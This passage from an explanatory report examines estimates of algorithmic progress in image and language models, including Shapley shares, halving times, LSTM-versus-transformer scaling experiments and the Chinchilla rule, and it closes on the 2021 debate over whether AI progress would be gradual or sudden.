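To divide up the gain in accuracy, they calculated Shapley shares for pairs of networks:

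| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary for general readers by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), rounds the overall split to 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. It attributes more than three quarters of the algorithmic part to better use of compute. The split covers the whole decade. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later.

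### Easy targets and wide intervals

To support their criticism that the 44-fold estimate depends on its target, Erdil and Besiroglu used their own model to calculate how fast the required compute falls at different levels of accuracy:

| Target accuracy (first guess) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

Nearly all of the variation comes at the highest accuracy targets. With the fitted values above, 2012 methods trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images cannot exceed 86% accuracy, because σ(D) is 0.86 and extra compute cannot raise it. Close to this ceiling, a slightly better use of data replaces an enormous amount of compute. Well below it, the choice of target hardly affects the halving time. This fits a check by Hernandez and Brown, who found a halving time of 17 months for ResNet-50's accuracy and 16 months for AlexNet's.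 The criticism is a good reason not to apply the 16-month figure to the best systems of the day, but it barely weakens the estimate for AlexNet's level of accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown's easy accuracy target does not explain why the two studies differ, although Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to it. At 60% accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu's own model gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. They also point out that retrained networks benefit from modern software libraries, but these mainly reduce running time rather than the number of operations.

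Imprecision alone may explain the gap between the estimates. Over seven years, a doubling time of 8.95 months gives a 670-fold gain, while the ends of the interval give tenfold and 13-million-fold gains. A 44-fold gain falls inside that range, as almost any plausible number would. Thompson and colleagues had earlier added a simple time trend to their own analysis and found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, a doubling about every 11 months. They suspected that this rate might apply more to networks behind the cutting edge than to the best ones.

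Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, nevertheless uses the central estimate as its baseline for algorithmic progress. It expresses the nine-month doubling time as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year.

### Whether compute can replace algorithms

The formula for C adds the year and the compute, so it assumes that a year of progress is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at any scale, whether for a student with one graphics card or a company with a thousand. It also implies that an old method with enough compute can always match a new one, except where data sets a limit.

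Compute and algorithms might instead be complements, each worth more when there is plenty of the other. One could test this by comparing a 2020 method with 100 units of compute, a 2021 method with 10 and a 2022 method with one. If the middle combination beat both of the others, that would suggest complementarity. Erdil and Besiroglu say they cannot settle the question with their data. Researchers in any given year tend to use similar amounts of compute, so the dataset has few old methods run with a lot of compute or new ones run with very little. Erdil and Besiroglu expect some complementarity when the ratio of compute to algorithmic progress is extreme, and they caution against using their model there.

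An experiment that Erdil and Besiroglu cite suggests that the assumption holds for some methods but not others. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error rate by more than half with no extra compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a design that does very well at large scale, performed poorly with the same small amount of compute and data. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar dependence on scale in language models.

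Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that selection bias also affects almost every estimate based on published results, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with the best algorithms also run the largest experiments, estimates attribute to scale some gains that came from algorithms. If good algorithms instead let developers get leading results from modest experiments, estimates understate the contribution of scale. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and a bigger sample of published networks would not remove the bias. Experiments that vary the algorithm while holding compute fixed avoid the problem.

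### Cheaper compute and more compute

Hernandez and Brown compared their 44-fold gain with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. OpenAI takes Moore's law to mean that the price of an operation halves every two years, which gives about an 11-fold gain (2^3.5) over seven years. On this comparison, algorithms contributed more than hardware. The 11-fold figure uses a nominal rate, and OpenAI notes that the actual trend had recently slowed. The 44-fold gain is a reduction in the number of operations needed, so it multiplies with the fall in price per operation. Together they would make an AlexNet-level network about 480 times cheaper to train.

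The fact that algorithms improved faster than Moore's law does not show that they contributed more than compute. Moore's law concerns the price of an operation, and after 2012 developers also bought far more operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before. This was mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

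The 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute that Hernandez and Brown calculated for 2012 to 2018 can be split accordingly:

| Source of growth, 2012–2018 | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compute (nominal Moore's law) | 8 | 13% |
| More compute at a given price | 37,500 | 67% |
| Better algorithms | 25 | 20% |

Gains from better algorithms were about three times those from cheaper compute, but they account for only a fifth of the total. This split is as speculative as the total, and the rows depend on one another because finding better algorithms takes compute.

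The compute used for image recognition alone grew in the same way. According to Thompson and colleagues, AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days in 2012, and ResNeXt-101 trained on eight chips for over ten days in 2017. In 2019, NoisyStudent trained on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days. That is roughly 550 times as many chip-days as AlexNet, and the chips were also faster.

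This additional compute was necessary because accuracy improves slowly as compute increases. Thompson and colleagues found that halving the error rate on ImageNet took about 500 times as much compute. At that rate, a developer that became 44 times more efficient on a fixed budget would cut its error rate by only about a third.

The efficiency gains gave their inventors little lasting advantage over competitors. Hernandez and Brown could retrain most of the networks from public code, and any competitor could do the same. By 2019 a university group could match AlexNet for a tiny fraction of the original cost, but it could not easily get 1,000 TPUs for a week. OpenAI suggested that governments consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI work were becoming too dependent on expensive computation.

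## Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most widely repeated estimate of algorithmic progress in AI is that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. Ho and colleagues took the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used on image classifiers and applied it to language models from 2012 to 2023. Forecasters have since adopted their estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites it alongside the two estimates for image recognition, with a warning that effective compute is a simplification. The study's other main result, which is quoted less often, is that more compute and data contributed more than better algorithms to the improvement in language models.

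### Ten years of published test scores

Ho and colleagues studied language models that others had trained. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested another 25 themselves. They scored the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For example, a loss of 4.0 is a perplexity of about 55.

The scores come from three standard tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text. Penn Treebank is an older collection, mostly of newspaper English. Researchers had reported scores on these tests for years, so a network from 2012 can be compared with one from 2022 on the same text, although none of the three is a demanding test for a modern model.

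For 231 models, the papers reported all the data the analysis needed: the score, the date, the number of parameters and the size of the training set. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from any one paper, since several variants of one design are not independent evidence. They excluded models that used distillation, automated architecture search or a searchable store of text, because these probably respond to scale differently. Because the dataset relies on published details, it can't capture gains that companies kept secret.

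### Adding the year to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues took the scaling law given earlier and let both its size term and its data term also shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date. The rates p and q measure how quickly better methods reduce each term when the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D stay the same. The preferred version leaves out the unavoidable loss E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data.

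A yearly reduction in the loss can be converted into an equivalent amount of data. The data term falls by a factor of e^(−q) each year, and D would have to grow by a factor of e^(q/β) to have the same effect. The same reasoning gives e^(p/α) for parameters. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add, and the halving time in years is

T = ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

The fitted values were α = 0.083, β = 0.030, p = −0.001 and q = 0.038. Better methods therefore made parameters almost no more useful, but each year of improvement had the same effect as training on about 3.5 times as much data. These rounded values give a T of 6.6 months, and the median over many random resamples of the data was 6.1 months.

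This is the reverse of the result for image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu attributed more than three quarters of algorithmic progress to better use of compute. The difference may not be real. A higher p usually came with a lower q in the resamples, so the data on language models support a combined rate much better than a split between parameters and data. Part of the measured gain in data efficiency also presumably comes from better text.

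The estimate is sensitive to small errors in β because β is so small. When loss responds weakly to data, matching even a slight improvement in loss takes far more data. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. If q stays at 0.038, a year of progress is equivalent to 6.7 times as much data at the low end of that interval and 2.1 times as much at the high end.

### How firm the eight months are

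A scaling law can include time in many reasonable ways. The rates could differ between the three tests, for example, or better methods could change the exponents α and β instead of shrinking the terms. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions (15 formulas, each with six settings for how strongly to penalise large coefficients). They fitted each version to all the language models but one, predicted the loss of the one left out, and repeated this for every model.

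The researchers' preferred version of the formula had an average squared error of about 0.048. Another version had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but it had more coefficients and gave a separate rate of progress for each test. A version with no progress over time had an error of about 0.063, so the date helps to predict performance. But an error of 0.048 still means that the formula typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22. A year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, which reduces the loss by about 0.1. The typical miss for a single model is therefore about as large as two years of algorithmic progress, and the trend is visible only because the data include many models.

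The published figures also changed between versions of the paper. The "eight months" dates from the preprint of March 2024. Before the final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined the different formulas. These are the halving times in months, with 95% intervals:

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
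| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

The published abstract still gives about eight months, now with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That interval is the better guide to the uncertainty because it comes from the combined formulas, and nobody knows which formula is right. The often-quoted range of 5 to 14 months comes from the preprint and covers only the preferred formula.

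Most robustness checks gave somewhat faster progress than the headline estimate. Correcting for vocabulary size, allowing for an unavoidable loss, and modelling the similarity between results from the same paper gave medians of 4.5 to 5.5 months. The definition of training data mattered more, because some papers reported 100 to 1,000 passes through the same text, which Ho and colleagues normally counted once. When they counted every pass, and assumed a single pass where a paper gave no number, the 95% interval included zero progress. They distrust that version because repeated text improves a model much less than new text does.

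Ho and colleagues found slower progress with a more direct check, in which they looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, much as Hernandez and Brown had done for AlexNet. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. This method doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the scaling law, but Ho and colleagues don't rely on its figures because few models qualify and the result depends on which model is the target.

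*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists the eight-month figure beside two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. An estimate derived from falling prices came to threefold a year, a halving time of about seven and a half months. The agreement is weak confirmation because Amodei's figure is a guess, the second estimate is based on prices rather than training runs, and the interval around the eight-month figure is wide enough to include almost any plausible number.

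### How a steady halving becomes 22,000-fold

If the compute needed halves every T months, then after m months it has fallen by a factor of 2^(m/T). Ho and colleagues applied this to the nine years from 2014, the date of their earliest model with known compute, to 2023. With T = 7.5, those 108 months contain 14.4 halvings, which reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. A halving time of exactly eight months would give a factor of about 12,000.

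Compounding magnifies the uncertainty. The last column below shows how long, at each rate, a developer would take to close a tenfold gap with better methods and no additional compute.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (low end of the 90% interval) | 130-fold | 10¹⁹-fold | 6 months |
| 6.1 months (preferred formula) | 3.9-fold | 210,000-fold | 20 months |
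| 7.5 months (combined formulas) | 3.0-fold | 22,000-fold | 25 months |
| 22.5 months (high end) | 1.4-fold | 28-fold | 6 years |

The fast rates in the top row are hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of them too. The bottom row is harder to dismiss. The two direct comparisons give doubling times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, which would compound to gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold over nine years.

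Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. A 22,000-fold gain would require a later model to match an early one trained with a huge amount of compute, and early researchers did not train such models. Ho and colleagues also do not claim that anyone could now shrink a training run by that factor. They found no compelling evidence that all the modern methods together would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

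### Why compute still gets most of the credit

Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known models to divide the improvement between its causes. The table gives a selection from the published version. The recurrent neural network (RNN) was the standard design for language models before the transformer, and an LSTM is an improved RNN. GPT-3 and Gopher are large transformers from OpenAI and DeepMind.

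| From | To | Larger models | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-2 | 72.1% | 16.1% | 12.1% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Ho and colleagues summarize their results as 60 to 95% of progress from compute and 5 to 40% from algorithms. "Compute" covers both larger models and more training data, since both require more operations. The ranges reflect the choice of models to compare and are not margins of error. The shares are point estimates meant as illustrations, and the algorithmic share for the earliest pair rose from 41% in the preprint to 44% in the published table.

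Algorithms can improve threefold a year and still account for a small share of progress if compute grows even faster. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every six months, compared with seven and a half months for algorithmic efficiency. Over the whole period, algorithms' logarithmic share is around 40%, as calculated earlier. (The exact figure depends on the growth in compute, which the paper reports as a factor of one million in its text and 17 million in its chart.) Compute often grows faster than this between landmark models, which lowers the share. If a model appears two years after another and uses 1,000 times as much compute, algorithms improving threefold a year contribute a factor of nine, and their logarithmic share is ln 9 / ln 9,000, or 24%.

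Algorithms' Shapley share, which is their share of the improvement in predictions, can be lower still. In the fitted formula, a tenfold larger model cuts the size term by 17%. A year of better methods is worth 3.5 times as much data, but it cuts the data term by less than 4%, so algorithms would need about five years to cut that term by 17%. Because loss responds weakly to data, algorithmic progress looks fast when measured in compute but has a small effect on performance.

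The share of progress due to algorithms fell from 44% for the first pair in the table to between 5% and 13% for the pairs that start with the 2018 transformer. Ho and colleagues attribute this mainly to a surge in spending on compute around 2018 and 2019. They found no sign that innovation slowed after the transformer. When they estimated separate rates of algorithmic progress before and after 2018, the later rate was if anything slightly faster. They warn that their data could not reveal a modest change in either direction.

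Copying published methods was therefore not enough for a company trying to catch up in those years. GPT-3 differed from a 2018 transformer mostly in size and training data, both of which the company had to pay for.

### The estimate for the transformer

An RNN reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can directly compare each token with the ones before it. To measure the effect of this change, Ho and colleagues multiplied the loss in their formula by an extra constant for transformers only, and fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models. In the published version, transformers had a loss 5.4% lower than other designs with the same size, data and date.

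They then calculated that an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to make up the difference, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The better-known range of 3 to 46 is the 95% interval from the preprint, which had a central estimate of 7.2. The conclusion of the published version still quotes that range. A 9.6-fold gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate, or 23% of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale.

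This estimate of the transformer's gain is rough. Three of the alternative formulas gave a notably larger gain. The tests may also favour older designs, since the transformer's advantage grows with the length of the passage and Ho and colleagues did not control for length. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving in translation lies outside the whole range, though it concerns a different task and a comparison with a different architecture. The transformer probably also made it practical to use far more compute, in which case some of the progress that the Shapley analysis attributes to scale depended on the transformer.

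### Weaknesses and later work

Like the image-recognition data, the dataset has few old methods run with a lot of compute or new ones run with very little. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Within that range, two well-known scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes, so the data can't show which one is right, and the halving time depends directly on the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by training old and new designs themselves at matched amounts of compute.

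Compute also grew steadily over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute of notable models, so a formula that includes the date may attribute effects of scale to the passage of time. They suggest that much of the measured progress came from this growth in compute rather than from a series of new ideas. Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effects of time and compute when hardly any model departs from the trend. The selection bias that Whitfill describes is a further problem.

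Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test, and small changes in procedure can look like years of progress. In one earlier experiment, splitting words into smaller pieces cut an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model like GPT-3 cut it from 8.27 to 5.59. If algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by 10% a year, each of these changes equals more than three years of it. Ho and colleagues also estimate that giving models more preceding text to use (longer context) could account for a loss reduction 10 to 60% as large as the one they attribute to algorithms. They expect most such differences to add noise rather than drive the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces text prediction with a capability score based on many benchmarks, which gives separate estimates for newer models. Its data contain too few starting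 models at different scales to test whether gains depend on compute.

The assumption that matters most for competition is that a new method brings the same gain at every scale, and Ho and colleagues' own paper contains evidence against it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Ho and colleagues calculated that the rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at that of PaLM, a much larger Google model. (The preprint had given factors of 1.75 and 4.) They also tried formulas in which the exponents changed. These predicted no better than the simple one, but the dataset had so few comparisons across scales that it was unlikely to show an advantage.

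Gundlach and colleagues test the assumption by experiment and can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. If they are right, start-ups and universities with little compute gained far less from the decade's published methods than the 22,000-fold figure implies, and the developers with the largest training runs gained the most.

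## From recurrent networks to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in language models' training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, but only for large training runs. In their own small-scale experiments, the transformer and all the later refinements they tested together cut the compute needed about eightfold. For a large 2023 model, they estimate a gain in the thousands. In 2021, before these measurements existed, several writers on AI argued about whether such a method could give its owner a sudden lead.

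### How the two designs process text

The most successful recurrent network was the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". Its running summary of the text is a list of numbers, called its memory, which it updates at every token:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The multipliers f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them at each token for every number in the list. The memory carries over almost unchanged when f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, and the old content disappears when f is close to 0.

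A recurrent network's memory is the same size after a thousand tokens as after ten, so a name from the start of a passage is available at the end only if every update in between has preserved it. A developer can enlarge the memory, but the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of its size, so doubling the memory takes about four times as much compute per token.

A transformer keeps separate lists of numbers for every earlier token. It calculates a list q, the query, from the current token and compares it with a list k, the key, from each earlier token. The score for each pair is q·k/√d, where d is the length of q and k. The transformer turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third list, the value, from each token. This operation, called attention, lets information pass from any earlier token to the current one in a single step.

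A transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. FLOP counts don't include this idle time, so the transformer's advantage in hours and dollars is larger than its advantage in FLOP.

The gap might widen with scale because of the difference in memory. A small model learns mostly from the last few words, which an LSTM handles well. Once a larger model has learned those patterns, more of its remaining errors depend on words further back. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues still found a widening gap when they trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Theorists have mostly traced the exponents of scaling laws to the training data rather than the network, so nobody has a well-established account of why the two designs scale differently.

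### Why a small difference in exponents matters

Suppose, with invented exponents, that the removable part of the loss falls as C^−0.045 for an old method and as C^−0.050 for a new one. Let C₀ be the compute at which the two methods tie. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs compute C′, where

(C′/C₀)^0.045 = (C/C₀)^0.050

Raising both sides to the power 1/0.045 gives C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^1.111. The gain is C′ divided by C:

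gain = (C/C₀)^0.111

The gain is a factor of 1 at C₀, 2.2 at a thousand times C₀, 4.6 at a million times and 10 at a billion times. The growth depends on the ratio of the exponents, so a difference of 0.005 matters more when both exponents are small.

The formula also applies below the tie. At a thousandth of C₀, the new method needs 2.2 times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher who could run only small experiments would reject it.

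C in this formula is the new method's compute. If we instead start from the old method's compute and calculate how much less the new method would need, the exponent is 0.100 and the gains are slightly smaller (2.0-fold at a thousand times C₀ and 7.9-fold at a billion times). The choice makes little difference when the two methods' exponents are this close, but it changes the result about tenfold for the LSTM and the transformer.

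*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* draws the same distinction for its capability score, which it models as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. For its main estimate, it assumes that better methods raise the whole line by the same amount. If they make the line steeper, capability improves more at large compute budgets than at small ones.

### Testing one innovation at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or revert one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

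| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains are smaller than the papers that introduced the methods would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found that inventors generally reported much larger gains than researchers who later compared the same methods with alternatives. The SGD result also depends on unusually careful tuning. SGD performed very poorly on transformers with batches of more than 128 examples.

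The gains from individual components also don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the gains measured for each component separately predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. An old component can perform badly in an ablation because it doesn't fit the newer ones around it, which they compare to a Model T engine that might do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. The 1.33 figure is uncertain, since it comes from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7.

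Going all the way from an LSTM to the modern transformer saved a factor of 7.9 at the same loss, where multiplication would predict 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then added three improvements that they had not tested, using other researchers' results:

- a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token
- about 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens

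The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues is about 290 times larger.

The data estimate is the least certain of the three. One study claimed a tenfold gain for its new dataset, but most of the older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of one another. Even a tenfold data gain would raise the total to only about 250.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only 20-fold. If the price of computation halves every two years, it falls 32-fold in a decade. On these figures, algorithms did no better than hardware at small scale.

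### Comparing whole scaling curves

To look for gains that grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers 1.6 to 29 million. All of them used the same web text and tokeniser, with 40 training tokens per parameter and a learning rate tuned separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. They then fitted

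L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

to the best loss each design achieved at each level of compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

By the same algebra as in the invented example, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, because 0.093/0.067 is 1.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that gain by about 2.4. The modern transformer's gain over the retro transformer grows by only about 11% per tenfold increase. The tested innovations since 2017 therefore reduce the compute needed by a nearly constant factor. Replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the slope.

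Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the budget of a 2023 model. Together with a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data, the curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule for model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
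| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 12% |

This works out at 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for a halving time of eight months. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could make up the rest. (Their original preprint gave a total of 6,930-fold, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the ICML conference in 2026 still does. Both versions attribute around 90% of the logarithmic gain to scale-dependent changes.)

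The 3,360-fold gain is the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for a total of about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain is smaller when the starting point is an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, since the published fits imply that a modern transformer could match it with about 365 times less compute. A developer limited to LSTMs would therefore need thousands of times the leader's compute to catch up, while a newcomer using transformers could match that developer's best model with a few hundred times less compute.

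### The Chinchilla rule

In 2020, OpenAI researchers published an influential rule for dividing compute, C, between model size and training text. In the form Gundlach and colleagues derive from it, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule gives text a much larger share. With the constants Gundlach and colleagues use, parameters should grow as C^0.45 and tokens as C^0.55.

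At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their formulas give:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2020) | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer could reach the loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The two rules give the same model at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so switching gains nothing there, but they diverge as compute budgets grow. At 10²³ FLOP, the gain is about sevenfold. The gain from switching rules therefore depends on scale, even though the network architecture stays the same.

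Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from DeepMind's fitted formula rather than measuring it in training runs. Their calculation also assumes that the developer would otherwise have followed the older rule exactly. Ho and colleagues put the gain at only 1.6-fold for PaLM, a far larger model than the one in the table, so the size of the gain is unsettled. A rival can learn the rule by reading the paper, but using it also requires enough text, nearly nine times as much in this example.

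### How far the extrapolation goes

The largest transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 65,000 times that compute, which magnifies small errors in the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponents without holding the curves to any measured point, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but those curves no longer fit the experiments.

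The narrower range includes 22,000, so the experiments are consistent with the total that Ho and colleagues calculated, but they contradict the assumption that small developers received the same gain. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all these variations.

A bigger worry is that the LSTM may not have had a fair test. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They took most of their settings from a strong 2017 recipe, which traces errors back through only 32 tokens at a time during training. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size. Better settings could still give the LSTM a steeper curve, and even a modest change in slope would shrink the 352-fold gain considerably.

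The earlier evidence that Gundlach and colleagues cite on the exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between pure transformers and part-LSTM models in how translation responded to more data.

In the preprint, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they called the compute frontier of 2025. That is far below the largest runs, and less than the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 used in 2020. If the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since then, they now exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 6,000 times the preprint's endpoint. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the fitted curves would put the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM near 300,000-fold. No experiment comes close to supporting that figure, and nobody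 has a practical reason to train an LSTM of that size.

### The choice of reference method

When the gain from a new method depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts the new method from the invented example, discovers nothing further, and increases its compute fourfold every year. Its efficiency rises by 17% a year relative to the old method, since 4^0.111 is 1.17, but doesn't change relative to the new one.

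Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they remain twice as efficient throughout, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures improvement over the methods that competitors already have.

A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is therefore assuming that compute will keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the preprint's results as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A developer whose compute is fixed at a low level should expect roughly the lower rate. At 1.5-fold a year, it would need 5.7 years to close a tenfold gap through better methods alone. At the usual estimate of threefold a year, it would need about 2.1 years.

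### Whether scaling led developers to these methods

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers would lose the gains that come only at larger scale. They would also find it harder to discover new methods, because a transformative one may look mediocre or even harmful in small experiments.

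Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large training runs. They illustrate the consequence with an extreme model in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If compute stays fixed, better algorithms help until A reaches T. Capability then stays at T² until the developer gets more compute, however good the algorithms become.

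They also suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers who are short of compute have little reason to look for such methods and no way to check that they work. If developers faced a long-term limit on compute, they might look for methods that get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The limit would then change the direction of algorithmic progress more than its speed.

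The Chinchilla rule fits this explanation well, because the older rule was nearly right at small budgets and its errors became serious only once developers trained much larger models. The transformer fits less well. Its inventors designed it for translation, and after a training run of only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, it already beat an older recurrent system in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. Scaling may still have determined which inventions survived, since researchers who expect more compute every year will keep the designs that use it well. Nobody has shown that researchers with fixed compute would find equally large gains of another kind. Experiments on finding better methods with total compute held fixed provide more direct evidence on this question.

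### The 2021 dispute over a sudden lead

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two long-standing researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any useful technology usually comes first, but he still gave a sudden transition about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change, more like the first aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not.

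The move from LSTMs to transformers became a test case for sudden jumps in progress. Christiano had said it didn't count as one because its measured effect was too small. He added that he would be surprised by an invention that made an unscalable method scalable.

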